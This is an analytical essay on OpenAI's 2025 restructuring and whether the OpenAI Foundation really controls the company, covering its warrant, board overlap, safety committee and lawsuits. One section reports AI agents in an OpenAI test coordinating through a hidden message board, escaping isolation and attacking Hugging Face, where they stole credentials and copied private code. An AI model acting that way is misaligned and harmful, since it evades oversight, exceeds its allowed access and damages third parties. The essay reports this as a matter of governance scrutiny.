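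Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI's answer is that the warrant positions the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success".

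Neither claim can be checked from public information. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the current caps for its various investors, so outsiders cannot value what the Foundation received or what it gave up. Delaware did hire its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and California based its agreement not to object on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Whitmer took the advisers' involvement as a sign that the warrant was unlikely to be trivial, but doubted that it would match the old caps.

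The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 supports the first part of that view. It listed $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of the year. If those rights are the warrant, the warrant made up about 16% of the $167 billion total. That percentage is based on an estimate of the warrant's value on one date, and it does not show how many shares the Foundation would receive at $5 trillion. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the equity alone at close to $200 billion.

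Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation oversees the safety of OpenAI's models, and a deadline for a tenfold rise in the share price gives it a reason to approve a release that it would otherwise delay for safety. The old right to profits above the cap had no such deadline. How strong this objection is depends partly on the unpublished terms. If the Foundation can qualify at any time within 15 years, a delay of a few months would matter little early on, but near the end it could make the Foundation lose the whole warrant. If only the price after 15 years counts, the Foundation could also lose the warrant by approving a rushed release that later caused a disaster.

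## Whether the Foundation's control is real

"Control" has three meanings in the argument over the Foundation. It can mean the legal right to decide, which the Foundation has over who sits on the PBC's board and over safety. It can mean having directors with enough independence, staff and information to use that right. Or it can mean a record of using the right when that costs the company money. Fried and Reiter are writing about legal rights when they conclude that the structure gives investors little protection. Most critics of the deal accept that the Foundation has those rights but doubt that its directors will use them.

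### The argument that control is nominal

The Foundation controls the PBC mainly by choosing its directors, and critics doubt that this gives it real control. When the deal closed, every member of the Foundation's board also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Directors who help run a company tend to see its problems as its managers do, so critics expect those who sit on both boards to side with the PBC. If they do, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors is nominal, because its board members would have to remove themselves from the PBC's board.

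Public Citizen, the consumer group that had asked for the nonprofit's dissolution, called its control "illusory" for this kind of reason. Several people interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* agreed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was less sure. He thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", but said its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and how close to OpenAI.

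Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the PBC, their power over appointments mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers as a defense against a takeover bid by Elon Musk. If the paper is right, the Class N shares do give the Foundation control, but that control benefits the sitting directors more than the charity.

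OpenAI and the two attorneys general rely on several safeguards. When directors act for the Foundation, they owe their duty to the mission, and those on both boards must take annual training in how their two roles differ. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, although the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The states can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy" about doing so.

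Training cannot make a director independent. The overlap is not new, since a single board ran both the charity and the business before October 2025, but the same people now have a second set of duties, which includes weighing shareholders' interests. On safety and security, the mission-only rule removes the conflict between the two sets of duties, because a director owes the same duty on both boards. The skeptical argument is therefore weaker for the release of a dangerous model than for lobbying, pricing or a share sale, where the duties can conflict.

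The rule does not remove directors' personal interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

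Making the Foundation's board more independent would not be enough to give it real control either. OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the company when it fired Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors forced it to take him back within days. A more independent board would face the same pressure.

### Five indicators and the first year

In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control, but a "significant downgrade" from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business. The assessment said the written conditions might lead the attorneys general to supervise OpenAI more actively than before.

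The assessment also welcomed a condition that the PBC adopt OpenAI's Charter. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include this "stop-and-assist" promise, and Not For Private Gain thinks it would have to for the promise to legally bind the company.

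The group proposed five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously: how directors handled their dual loyalties, a new independent director, an independent chief executive for the Foundation, staff for the Safety and Security Committee, and public reporting. After a year, OpenAI had clearly met only one.

No public evidence shows how directors handle their dual loyalties. OpenAI has not described a case in which the two roles conflicted, or said whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. In July 2026 it added two directors to both boards: David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the custody bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI profiles both men's companies as customers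 on its website.

The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second Foundation director who was not also a director of the PBC. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, until 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He kept his government post but in that role will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

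Christiano's views make him unlikely to approve OpenAI's decisions automatically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, and his appointment cannot meet that standard.

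Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board as well. If removing a PBC director takes a simple majority of the Foundation's board, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of four of those nine. They are closer to a majority on the SSC, which had four members at closing. If none has left, Christiano's arrival makes them two of its five members. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent".

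The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its progress. There was also no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations. The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The PBC must provide them with the staff they reasonably need, so a lack of publicly known staff would suggest either that they had not asked for any or that OpenAI had not disclosed the help they received.

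Public reporting is the hardest indicator to assess. The PBC's first annual report on progress towards its mission was due around the end of October 2026, but there is no clear public evidence that OpenAI published it. By September, OpenAI had also not said how it would carry out the stop-and-assist promise.

The Foundation's giving is weak evidence of whether it controls the PBC, because most of it does not require the Foundation to oppose the company. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. That is about 0.025% of the value of its holdings at the end of the year, though the deal had closed only two months earlier. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks, but at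 closing it gave no timetable. It now lists programs in both fields and a third for civil society. Funding research that exposed faults in OpenAI's own models would be stronger evidence of control.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the Foundation uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

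The testimony is evidence against the claim that the committee has no real power. But Kolter has chaired the SSC since 2024, and the public account of his testimony does not date the delays, so some may have come before the conversion. The account also omits which models were delayed and for how long. A month's delay to OpenAI's main model during a race with Google would test the committee's power much more than a week's delay to a minor product. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them for a major sacrifice.

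Soon after the deal, Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just threats to human survival.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain calls the incident the most significant test yet of the new structure. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through an improvised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

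OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The agents had been using a makeshift message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The monitors that check models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

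Two employees had also warned executives by email months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, commercial timing influenced a safety decision. That still might not have broken the mission-only rule, which expressly binds the PBC's directors and SSC members but not the executives below them.

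The attack came from testing, so the SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have prevented it. But the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", and could have required better isolation or monitoring if it had known of the problem. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the June warning or the server crash. If the committee learns about models mainly when they are ready for release, it will miss dangers that arise during testing.

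The SSC's only publicly known role came after the incident. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

On 18 August, after the attack, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It restarted its largest training run ten days later. In late September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. These steps show that OpenAI would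 accept some delay for safety. They are evidence of Foundation control only if the SSC asked for them, and OpenAI has not made clear whether it did.

The release of OpenAI's Astra model around the start of September was more plainly the committee's responsibility. OpenAI had judged, at least provisionally, that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI promised to update it, but Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising protections it should have settled in advance. Since the SSC has the final say on releases, it must have approved Astra or at least chosen not to stop it, but its reasons are not public.

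The committee also depends on the PBC's safety staff for much of what it knows. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in investigating the attack. In a public letter, three former employees disputed the allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with a statement and an internal memo. If safety staff fear for their jobs, part-time directors may not hear about problems in time, regardless of their formal rights to information.

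### California's lawsuit

California sued both OpenAI Group PBC and the Foundation on 16 November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

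The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute as the legal basis for the suit, not the California memorandum. The introduction does not mention the memorandum, refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", and does not single out any wrongdoing by the Foundation's directors or the SSC. The state could therefore win without a court deciding whether the Foundation had supervised the PBC properly. Bonta argues that the danger is urgent by quoting a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The words match Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board, though the complaint attributes them to current and former OpenAI employees.

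In a September interview, before the suit, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described the incidents as accidents during tests of experimental models. He said the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He also said the company now monitored all its training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training. On the day of the interview, however, OpenAI disclosed another escape, the first since it had introduced preventive measures.

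### The Musk trial and the planned listing

Musk's lawsuit, which went before a jury in 2026, did not undo the conversion. It helps in judging the Foundation's control mainly through the evidence it produced, including Kolter's testimony and documents on directors' outside interests. A court filing showed that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general later asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

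OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for its planned listing. In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, asked the SEC in a letter to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its structure. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two members of the coalition, goes further, urging the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI has done so. It warns investors that a charity bound to put its mission above the share price has almost complete control over the board.

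This seems to conflict with Aguilar's complaint to CalMatters nine months earlier that the company influenced the nonprofit. The two positions are compatible if the Foundation has strong legal rights that its current directors are reluctant to use. But shareholders would want assurance that the Foundation will not suddenly put the mission ahead of their returns, while the public needs directors who are prepared to do so. A listing would add to the pressure on the directors, because investors could respond to a delayed model by selling their shares the same day.
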